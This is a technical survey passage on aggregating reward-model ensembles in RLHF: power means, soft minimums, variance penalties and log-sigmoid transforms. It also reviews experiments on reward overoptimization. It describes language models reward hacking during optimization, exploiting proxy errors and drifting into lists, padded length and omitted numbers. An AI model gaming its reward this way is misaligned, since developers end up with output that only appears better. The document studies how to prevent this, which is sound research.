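e^(r(A)) / e^(r(B))

If the exponentiated rewards of A and B are 6 and 2, people prefer A three times out of four. The ratio of two exponentiated rewards is therefore the odds that people prefer one response to the other, and power means depend on ratios. Adding a constant c to all members' rewards multiplies every exponential by e^c, which doesn't change a power mean's ranking.

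To get back to the reward scale, we take the logarithm of the result:

log M_p(e^r) = log [((e^(pr_1) + ... + e^(pr_n))/n)^(1/p)] = (1/p) log((e^(pr_1) + ... + e^(pr_n))/n)

With p = −k, this is

−(1/k) log((e^(−kr_1) + ... + e^(−kr_n))/n)

which is the soft minimum, the same formula as the Kolm–Pollak rule for utilities with an arbitrary common zero. As p goes to 0, the power mean of the exponentials becomes their geometric mean, and the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. Since the logarithm of e^r is r, the result is the ordinary average of the rewards.

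The ordinary average thus has exponent 1 on one scale and exponent 0 on the other:

| Rule | Exponent for the rewards | Exponent for the exponentiated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of positive rewards | 0 | None |
| Ordinary average of the rewards | 1 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the average of e^r | None | 1 |
| Soft minimum with k = 1 | None | −1 |
| Minimum | −∞ | −∞ |

If a developer says only "we used p = 1", readers can't tell whether p applies to the rewards or to the exponentiated rewards, and the choice can change which answer scores higher. Suppose one answer has rewards 3 and 3 and another has rewards 0 and 5. With p = 1 for the rewards, the first answer scores higher, 3 to 2.5. With p = 1 for the exponentiated rewards, the second scores higher, 4.31 to 3 after taking the log, because e^5 is so large.

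The literature contains this ambiguity too. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) applies the exponential formula to different people's rewards and calls the case of exponent 0 utilitarianism. Montero and colleagues call the same average the geometric or Nash case. Both descriptions are correct, the first for rewards and the second for their exponentials, so interpreting an exponent requires knowing which scale it refers to.

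Exponentiation also doesn't line up the zeros of different models. Adding 5 to all of one model's rewards makes its exponentials about 148 times as large. Among the power means, only the geometric mean is sure to rank responses the same way after such a change, and it ranks them the same way as the ordinary average of the rewards. Developers still need to center each model's scores before they use a soft minimum.

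### The soft minimum as a contest with an adversary

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, reach the soft minimum without mentioning power means. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, so that an ensemble of n members is a belief giving each member's score a probability of 1/n. Then they imagine an adversary who may shift this belief toward the low scores but pays for the shift. If q_i is the adversary's new probability for score r_i, the adversary chooses the probabilities that minimize

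(q_1 r_1 + ... + q_n r_n) + β × (q_1 log(nq_1) + ... + q_n log(nq_n))

The first term is the expected reward under the new belief. The second is β times the KL divergence from the original belief, which is zero if the two beliefs are the same. This caution makes sense because optimization tends to select overrated answers.

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one member to another can't lower the total. This requires r_i + β log(nq_i) to be the same for every member, which gives

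q_i = e^(−r_i/β) / (e^(−r_1/β) + ... + e^(−r_n/β))

Write S for the average of the e^(−r_i/β). Then nq_i = e^(−r_i/β)/S, and therefore

β log(nq_i) = −r_i − β log S

When we average this over the new belief, the cost of the shift is minus the expected reward, minus β log S. Adding the expected reward cancels it and leaves

−β log S = −β log((e^(−r_1/β) + ... + e^(−r_n/β))/n)

This is the soft minimum with k = 1/β, and β sets where it falls between mean and worst-case aggregation. When the penalty for shifting belief is very large (β → ∞), the adversary leaves belief unchanged and the result is the average. When there is no penalty (β → 0), the adversary puts all belief on the lowest score and the result is the minimum.

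Suppose four of five members score an answer 2 and the fifth scores it −3. The average is 1. With β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the −3 from 20% to 97%, which lowers the expected reward to −2.87. Adding the penalty of 1.45 for this change gives the soft minimum, −1.42. With β = 0.25, the adversary moves nearly all the probability to the −3, and the soft minimum is −2.60.

The combined score can't fall below −3, the lowest score any member gave, because the adversary can only redistribute belief among the members' scores. It also can't exceed the lowest score by more than β log n, the penalty for moving all belief to one member. For five members and β = 0.25, that penalty is 0.40, which accounts for the gap between −3 and −2.60.

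In finance, the soft minimum is the entropic risk measure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains it as the guaranteed amount of money that someone with an exponential utility function would find as good as a gamble. In these terms, the five scores describe a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $3. The gamble gains $1 on average, but someone with β = 1 would pay up to $1.42 to avoid it.

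β has the same unit as the rewards. A score one point lower gets e^(1/β) times as much weight, which is 2.7 times for β = 1 and 55 times for β = 0.25. Multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on a ranking as dividing β by 10, so a reward model that becomes more confident, and spreads its scores further apart, makes the same β more cautious. A value of β tuned for one ensemble may be wrong for the next.

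Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the strength of the KL penalty on the language model, which leaves one less setting to tune. They acknowledge that the two have different roles and need not be equal. The KL penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point, while the adversary's β reflects distrust of the reward models. A developer may well want a weak KL penalty because the reward models are good, but if the two settings are equal, weakening the penalty also makes the method more cautious about those models.

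### The variance penalty as a special case

A variance penalty also follows from the adversary's problem if the uncertain reward is normally distributed. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the adversary's value is exactly

μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance. For other distributions it is only the start of a series, whose next term corrects for skew. The table compares it with the exact soft minimum for the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, which have a variance of 4:

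| β | Soft minimum | Average minus variance/(2β) | Adversary's probability for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1 | 97% |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | −3 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −7 | Nearly 100% |

At β = 0.25, the penalized value is −7, four points below the lowest score that any member gave. The usual sample estimate of the variance, which divides by 4 instead of 5, would make it −9. Correcting for skew helps at β = 4, where it changes the value from 0.50 to 0.375, but at β = 1 it changes the value from −1 to −3, which is much worse.

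The penalty overshoots because it violates monotonicity, which means that it can give a member negative weight. If one score rises slightly, the soft minimum rises by q_i times as much, where q_i is the adversary's probability for that member, and a probability is never negative. The penalized average instead rises by

(1/n) × (1 − (r_i − μ)/β)

times as much, which is negative for any score more than β above the average. At β = 0.25, this weight is −0.6 for each member that gave a 2. An optimizer could therefore gain by finding answers that the favorable members like a little less.

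Whether −7 is absurd depends on what the five scores represent. If the true reward must be one of them, nothing below −3 makes sense. If they are five draws from a wide bell curve, much lower values are possible, and a cautious estimate should allow for them. Hahami and colleagues give both readings some weight. They call the penalty too pessimistic at small β when the members split into two groups, yet they recommend it as the default for small ensembles because a handful of scores are too few to show much about the finer shape of the distribution. But by their own figures, the variance of five normally distributed scores has a typical error of about 71%. With β = 0.25, that error changes the penalty in our example by more than 5 points, which exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

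### Optimism about uncertain rewards

Changing the sign of the exponent turns caution into optimism. Hahami and colleagues get this version from a Bayesian argument. Suppose an answer with reward r counts as a success with probability proportional to e^(r/β), and we want the language model to give answers in proportion to their chance of success, weighted by how likely the starting model was to give them. If r is uncertain, we average e^(r/β) over the possible values. The reward that leads to this behavior is

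β log((e^(r_1/β) + ... + e^(r_n/β))/n)

which is never below the average. With β = 1, it gives our five scores 1.78 instead of 1. The effect is stronger when one member is enthusiastic and the rest are not. For the scores −3, −3, −3, −3 and 2, the average is −2 but the optimistic value is 0.42, because e^2 is about 150 times e^(−3).

The argument is sound if the members' scores are right on average for the answers in question. Then a 20% chance of an excellent answer can be worth more than the certainty of a mediocre one. Optimization undermines that assumption, because a search that exploits one member's error finds an answer that this member scores high and the other four score low. With β = 1, the optimistic rule is the plain average of the exponentiated rewards. Exponentiating rewards to make them positive and then averaging them therefore makes disagreement raise the reward, even though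 this might seem the neutral choice.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Under the methods so far, a rise in reward from 5 to 6 counts as much as a rise from −1 to 0, at least when all members agree. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argued that this is a mistake. Suppose one answer beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice the difference, and the reward model probably can't measure it. But the rewards differ by 2.3 points, so with a KL penalty of strength 1, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10.

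Wang and colleagues start from a different goal, which is to have the language model produce answers as it did before, but only good ones. Call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward). To multiply it by the probability of being good instead, the reward must be

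u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The subtraction removes the arbitrary constant for the prompt, and the logarithm of the sigmoid determines which improvements count:

| Reward above the reference, r − r_ref | Transformed reward u | Gain in u per point of reward |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5.01 | 0.99 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

An extra point of reward adds nearly a full point to the transformed score when the reward is far below the reference, but almost nothing when it is far above. The transformation therefore gives more weight to improving bad answers than to improving good ones. In the example above, the better answer becomes only 1.01 times as likely relative to the other.

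The transformation also changes how objectives combine. If an answer has a 0.9 probability of being good at each of two things, its transformed rewards add up to log(0.9 × 0.9) = log 0.81. This is the log probability that the answer is good at both, if the two judgments are independent given the prompt and the answer. For an answer with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99, the product is about 0.45, so training favors the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8. The raw rewards add up to 4.39 for both answers, so a plain sum doesn't distinguish them.

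Both sums correspond to power means with exponent 0, or geometric means. Adding raw rewards ranks answers by the geometric mean of their odds of beating the references, while adding transformed rewards ranks them by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Odds have no upper limit, so with raw rewards, a high enough reward on one criterion can make up for any failure on another. Transformed rewards limit this compensation because a probability can't exceed 1.

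The reference determines where the gains level off. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of their rewards as the reference. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as reference answers. Lowering the reference for one objective makes its reward level off sooner and shifts the training effort to the other objectives, so references have a similar effect to the weights in a weighted sum.

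In their experiments, a small language model trained on transformed rewards beat one trained on raw rewards at every distance from the starting model. It also relied less on tricks such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. The transformation also clearly helped in best-of-n with two objectives, where answers stay close to the starting model's and there is little overoptimization to prevent, which suggests that balancing the objectives better is itself useful. Using only the centering step made no difference, as the theory predicts, because shifting rewards by a constant for each prompt doesn't change the best policy. Using only the log-sigmoid step made results worse, because its bend then fell at an arbitrary point for each prompt.

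A later comparison was less favorable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters on several versions of one reward. They then had another language model compare its answers with the starting model's, correcting for length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
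| Standardized with a running mean and deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centered reward | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centered reward | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid prevented the collapse that the raw reward caused, but the model still ended up slightly worse than it began. Fu and colleagues, who proposed the plain sigmoid, argue that rewards should be bounded because very large ones destabilize the part of the training algorithm that predicts future reward. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one, which may explain its weaker result. Their comparison used only one reward, so it doesn't test how the log-sigmoid combines several, which is its main appeal. The standardization result is still a warning that putting scores on a common scale makes them comparable but doesn't stop an optimizer from exploiting them.

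### Combining output distributions

Instead of combining rewards, a developer can train one language model per reward and combine the probabilities that the models give to each answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use a close connection between the two. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for reward r_i is

π_i(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r_i(y)/β) / Z_i

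where π_ref is the starting model and Z_i makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the geometric mean of n such policies averages the exponents. After rescaling, the result is exactly the policy that training on the average reward would have produced. Shi and colleagues use this to change the weights of different objectives while the model is writing, without training it again.

The geometric mean appears here only because the penalty is the KL divergence from the trained model to the starting one. If training instead penalizes the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, the same average of rewards corresponds to a harmonic mean of the policies. On this third scale, the ordinary average of the rewards has exponent −1.

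For exponents other than 0, combining policies resembles applying the exponential formula to the rewards, and a negative exponent gives a soft minimum. The match is exact only if all the Z_i are equal, because dividing by Z_i shifts each model's rewards by its own constant. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* states the equivalence for people whose rewards have a common lower bound, but a common lower bound doesn't make the Z_i equal. Suppose one person's rewards for two answers are 0 and 1 and another's are 0 and 5. Averaging their choice probabilities gives the second answer a probability of 86%, while combining the rewards first, with the same exponent of 1, gives it 99%.

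Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, ask which exponents are reliable for combining predictions. They take the power mean of the probabilities that several models give to each outcome and rescale the results to add up to 1. Their measure of success is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. For exponents from 0 to 1, the combination always does at least as well as the models do on average, whatever the outcome. The proof has two steps:

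- A power mean with p ≥ 0 is at least the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the models' average log-likelihood.
- A power mean with p ≤ 1 is at most the ordinary average. The averages add up to 1 over all outcomes, so the power means add up to at most 1, and rescaling can only raise them.

The guarantee fails for exponents below 0 when the models disagree. Suppose two classifiers give the correct one of two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The minimum is 0.01 for the correct label and 0.1 for the wrong one, which rescales to 0.091 for the correct label. This is less than the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.01, which is 0.095, so the combination has a lower log-likelihood than the two classifiers do on average. For exponents above 1, the guarantee fails when the models agree on the correct label. Suppose both classifiers give that label 0.9, but one gives two wrong labels 0.03 and 0.07 while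 the other gives them 0.07 and 0.03. The maximum then rescales to 0.865 for the correct label, which is less than the 0.9 that each classifier gave it.

Razafindralambo and colleagues also tested ensembles of ten classifiers. The best exponent was between 0.3 and 0.5 for images of skin lesions, between 0.6 and 1 for film reviews, and about 1.4 for photographs of 100 kinds of object. Strongly negative exponents performed poorly, and taking the minimum was worse than using a typical single model.

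In terms of rewards, the reliable range of exponents from 0 to 1 runs from the ordinary average into the optimistic rules and includes no cautious ones. But this result is about prediction, where the models' mistakes don't affect the outcomes. A classifier's errors don't change the photographs it classifies, whereas optimizing a language model moves it toward answers that its reward models overrate. A negative exponent may therefore make an ensemble safer to optimize against, even if it makes the ensemble's predictions worse.

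## Experiments with cautious reward ensembles

Researchers need to know the true quality of the answers that optimization finds to tell whether a cautious rule makes an ensemble safer to optimize against. Human judgments are expensive because measuring a small difference takes many of them. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges. The first experiments with ensembles were based on their design.

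### The gold reward model

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers.

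They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. With the gold score set to 0 at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly further optimization reduces the gains. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

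Larger proxies had a lower β, so they withstood more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

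Later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods, which train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall it describes. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their new scaling law, which includes the amount of comparison data, explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

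### Five reward models that differ only in their seed

Coste and colleagues tested in 2023 whether an ensemble could prevent the fall. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the language model they optimized had 1.4 billion, and most of their proxies had 44 million. They compared the average of five proxies' scores, their minimum, and their average minus λ times their variance, both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels flipped.

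The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, which took about 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts. With clean labels, none of the three rules led to overoptimization, and their final scores were up to about 30% higher than the typical single reward model's. With noisy labels, the gain rose to as much as 75%, but the average led to overoptimization, while the minimum and the variance penalty still did not. The percentages depend partly on where the comparison stops, because a single model does worse the further optimization continues past its peak.

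Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where cautious combination still needed a KL penalty, though a much weaker one than a single reward model did. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which restricted the language model so much that quality suffered. With noisy labels, the average worked best with a KL penalty of 0.1.

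Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five proxies disagreed during reinforcement learning. When the reward was the proxies' average, the variance among them grew to roughly two and a half to three times its starting value. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%, as one would expect when variance is penalized. The growth under the average suggests that the language model was moving toward answers that some proxies overrated and others did not.

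The results weren't very sensitive to the settings. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, though ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Most reasonable values of λ worked. The cautious rules also still outperformed single models when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the language model.

### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about caution. They suspected that reward models differing only in their fine-tuning seed are too similar, since all start from the same pretrained language model. So at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

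Two of their tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and the other for helpful dialogue replies. All 25 models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they often disagreed about which of many answers was best. When two of the largest models chose from 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they did not. Models with the same pretraining also overrated each other's choices. A summary that one model picked as the best of 64 got an average score of 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from the others.

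The next table shows how often the best-of-n answer beat an ordinary answer from the starting model. Each ensemble has five members with 3 billion parameters each, and a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences judges which answer is better.

| Score used to choose the answer | Summaries, n = 64 | Dialogue, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, average | 87.3% | 80.5% |
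| Same pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining, average | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, average minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The differences between rules are small, but the average comes first on both tasks and the minimum comes last among the ensembles with different pretraining. The minimum still beats a single reward model everywhere. For summaries, different pretraining matters more than the rule, since even the minimum of the more diverse ensemble beats the average of the less diverse one. For dialogue, the rule matters more than different pretraining.

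Arbitrary zero points in the members' scores are unlikely to explain the minimum's weak results, because Eisenstein and colleagues trained the members with the penalty that lines up their scores. With the smallest reward models, the cautious methods did slightly better than the average. On summaries, using members with 220 million parameters that differed in pretraining, the average won 72.1% of the time, the minimum 72.7% and the average minus the standard deviation 73.1%.

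Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further than best-of-n did, and overoptimization became visible. The table shows the judge's average score for dialogue replies after training against the smallest reward models. Lower rows have a weaker KL penalty and therefore more optimization. "SD" is the standard deviation among the ensemble members.

| KL penalty | Single model | Same pretraining, average | Same pretraining, average minus SD | Different pretraining, average | Different pretraining, average minus SD |
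|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

At the weakest penalty, quality collapses with a single model and nearly collapses with an ensemble whose members share pretraining. It falls much less with an ensemble whose members have different pretraining. Subtracting the standard deviation helps the ensemble with shared pretraining and hurts the one with different pretraining. The pattern is the same for summaries at their weakest penalty, but the differences are smaller. With the largest reward models, subtracting the standard deviation from an ensemble with shared pretraining lowered quality on both tasks. The reinforcement learning results cover the average, the median and subtracting the standard deviation, but not the minimum.

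### Failures that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the optimized language models actually wrote. They found five habits that the ensembles did nothing to prevent, because every member gave them high scores:

- In dialogue, the share of replies in list format rose to about 50%. In the human preference data it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected replies alike.
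- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text that these summaries had in common with the original post also doubled.
- On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy in summaries of news articles, the summaries became much shorter.
- The news summaries also left out numbers.

Some of these habits came from a real pattern in the data, where annotators preferred slightly longer summaries and ones that copied a little more. The reward models extended this pattern far beyond the lengths in their training data, and optimization exploited this. The last two habits make sense because a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong. On that task, ensembles improved little on single models, and varying the pretraining made almost no difference.

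The minimum can't correct such a failure, because even the lowest score is too high. A variance penalty doesn't help either when the members agree. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later described this limit mathematically.

The judge may have had some of the same faults because it was trained on the same data. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data. Ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2's verdicts revealed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning, so the scores in the table above may be too high.

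### Possible reasons for the conflict

The two studies agree that ensembles beat single reward models. They disagree about whether the average is good enough, and their designs differ in many ways:

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Gold reward model, with 0% or 25% of labels flipped | Human annotators, for summaries of posts and dialogue |
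| Source of the answers in the training data | The language model they later optimized | Mostly other systems |
| Size of the reward models | 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, mostly 44 million | 220 million to 3 billion parameters |
| Difference between members | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed |
| Largest n in best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 |
| Judge of quality | The gold reward model | A larger reward model with the same training data, and PaLM 2 |
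| Penalty for disagreement | λ × variance | One standard deviation |

The evidence for label noise is the most direct, because Coste and colleagues varied it while keeping the rest of the design the same. With clean labels, the average avoided overoptimization in best-of-n just as the cautious rules did. Random flips probably cause errors that vary with the seed, since small models may fit different chance patterns in the data, and cautious rules are well suited to such errors. Human annotators also make careless mistakes, but their consistent tastes, such as a liking for longer summaries, bias all the members in the same direction.

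The amount of optimization is another likely reason. The KL divergence for best-of-n is 3.2 at n = 64 and 8.4 at n = 12,500. An average that works well among 64 answers could still fail among thousands, which are more likely to include one that a single member badly overrates. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reinforcement learning runs of Eisenstein and colleagues went much further and the average still did well when the members had different pretraining.

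The size and diversity of the reward models also matter, and the studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues found that caution helped when they used small reward models with shared pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that it helped when they used their smallest models with shared pretraining and a weak KL penalty. If models with different pretraining make more independent mistakes, averaging already cancels many of them, and being more cautious mainly means discarding good answers.

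Coste and colleagues may have found so few shared failures because they trained their proxies on answers from the same language model that later generated the best-of-n candidates. Most candidates therefore resembled the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their dialogue reward models on replies from a different and much larger language model, so the reward models had to score unfamiliar text from the start. Models that extrapolate from the same examples can easily make the same errors.

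The penalties for disagreement also differ. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5, which Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n, is very small for mild disagreement and large for severe disagreement. It is 0.125 when the standard deviation among the members is 0.5, and 8 when the standard deviation is 4. That could suit a search in which most candidates are ordinary and a few exploit one member's error. But the minimum has no such penalty, and it still did well in one study and poorly in the other, so the form of the penalty explains at most a small part of the difference in results.

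On this evidence, a cautious rule is worth trying when the reward models are small and share their pretraining, their labels are noisy, and the optimization is strong. With larger and more diverse reward models, the average is the better default.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to run as one. In 2024, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed weight averaging, which Eisenstein and colleagues list among the more efficient kinds of ensemble. The developer fine-tunes several reward models and averages their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to produce a single model that takes no more computation to run than one of the originals.

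If the parameters differ only a little, the score is nearly linear in the differences, so the averaged model's score is close to the average of the separate scores. Weight averaging therefore belongs at the p = 1 end of the range for rewards and is an alternative to cautious aggregation. It produces only one score, so the developer can't take a minimum or measure disagreement without going back to the separate models.

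Averaging weights also requires models that started from the same pretrained network. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two units, each of which multiplies the input by two weights in turn. In one network, the first unit has weights 2 and 3, and both of the second unit's weights are 0. In another, the units are swapped. Both networks multiply the input by 6, but after averaging, each unit has weights 1 and 1.5, so the new network multiplies the input by 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Separately pretrained networks can differ in this way throughout, so weight averaging is hard to combine with different pretraining, which was the more useful kind of diversity in the experiments on human preferences.

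### The minimum in direct preference optimization

In 2026, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* applied the ensemble minimum to DPO. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one language model on each. To save memory, the models share all their parameters except small sets of added weights. PEPO then gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, after an adjustment that aligns the models' zero points.

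Suppose two members need no adjustment and give three possible answers these probabilities:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Minimum, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Answer B is neither member's most likely answer, but it becomes the most likely one after rescaling because it is the only answer to which both members assign a reasonably high probability. To sample from the rescaled distribution, PEPO draws an answer from one member and keeps it with a probability equal to the smaller of the two members' probabilities for that answer, divided by the probability under the member that produced it. Here it keeps half of the draws. It discards more draws when the members disagree more.

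In tests with language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, plain DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got clearly worse. A version of PEPO that takes the minimum for each token, instead of for the whole answer, improved and then leveled off. At its best, it beat the starting model 76.1% of the time with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model. The better of two other cautious variants of DPO reached 70.7% and 82.8%. PEPO needed three ensemble members for the Llama model and two for the others. Adding more members made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each member had less data to learn from. Coste and colleagues avoided that problem by training every member on all the data.

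These experiments show that a pessimistic ensemble can prevent overoptimization in DPO, but they don't isolate the effect of the minimum. The baselines are single models, so the gain could come partly from using an ensemble. In the same work, taking the minimum over whole answers was so slow that evaluating one model took about 80 hours, because the share of accepted draws fell toward zero during training. A faster variant replaced the minimum with the average probability minus η times the standard deviation. The theoretical guarantee requires η = √(L − 1) for L members, which puts the result at or below the minimum, but η = 0.1 worked better in practice. This nearly average rule had a higher win rate than the token-by-token minimum. That suggests strong caution may be unnecessary, although the two rules also differ in whether they apply to whole answers or single tokens.

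### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Disagreement is only one possible warning sign. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use another one and need only a single reward model. They train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the language model. The predictor tends to make larger errors on unusual answers, so its error serves as a measure of novelty. In best-of-n, the method picks the answer with the highest value of

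reward − λ × (size of the prediction error)²

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested it there, on the harder problems of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which also includes reasoning outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512, the largest they tried:

| Test | Reward only: best, n = 512 | Reward with penalty: best, n = 512 | Penalty only: best, n = 512 |
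|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduces the damage from a large n. On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward works best, so the reward model made the choices worse there. Part of the benefit may come from formatting, because correctly formatted answers are common in the predictor's training data and the method can favor them without detecting sound reasoning. In one example, the answer with the highest reward out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

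A more accurate predictor gave slightly worse results because it also reproduced the features of unusual answers, and so no longer flagged them. The choice of features mattered more. With the same λ, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9% when the predictor had to reproduce the features of a random network instead of those of the reward model.

This caution differs from that of a low exponent because there is only one reward, so there is nothing to aggregate. It could in principle catch a failure that all members of an ensemble share, such as a sudden increase in lists, because an answer can be unfamiliar even when every reward model scores it highly. But it would also penalize an unusual answer that is better.

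### Conservative training before reinforcement learning

A developer can also be cautious by keeping the language model close to its starting point. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues reported in *Pessimism's Paradox* (June 2026) that this can make reward hacking worse. They trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters by DPO with three values of β, where a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then applied reinforcement learning to each version, using the average of three reward models as the reward, and measured true quality by accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of reward hacking was 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest.

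The evidence for this paradox is weak. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The KL penalty during reinforcement learning also depended on β, so the results don't separate the effect of the earlier DPO training from that of the later penalty. The measure is also problematic. It adds up the amounts by which reward exceeds accuracy, each relative to its starting value, and ignores every moment when the difference is negative, which was most of the training. With the lowest β, the difference fell as far as −3 million, probably because one of the starting values was close to zero.

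Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to conservative DPO making answers less varied and pushing them into regions where the reward models are unreliable. Their measurements only partly fit this explanation. The reward models did disagree more about the answers of the more conservative versions. But the three versions had almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied their outputs are, and the most conservative version's answers were closest to the reward models' training data.

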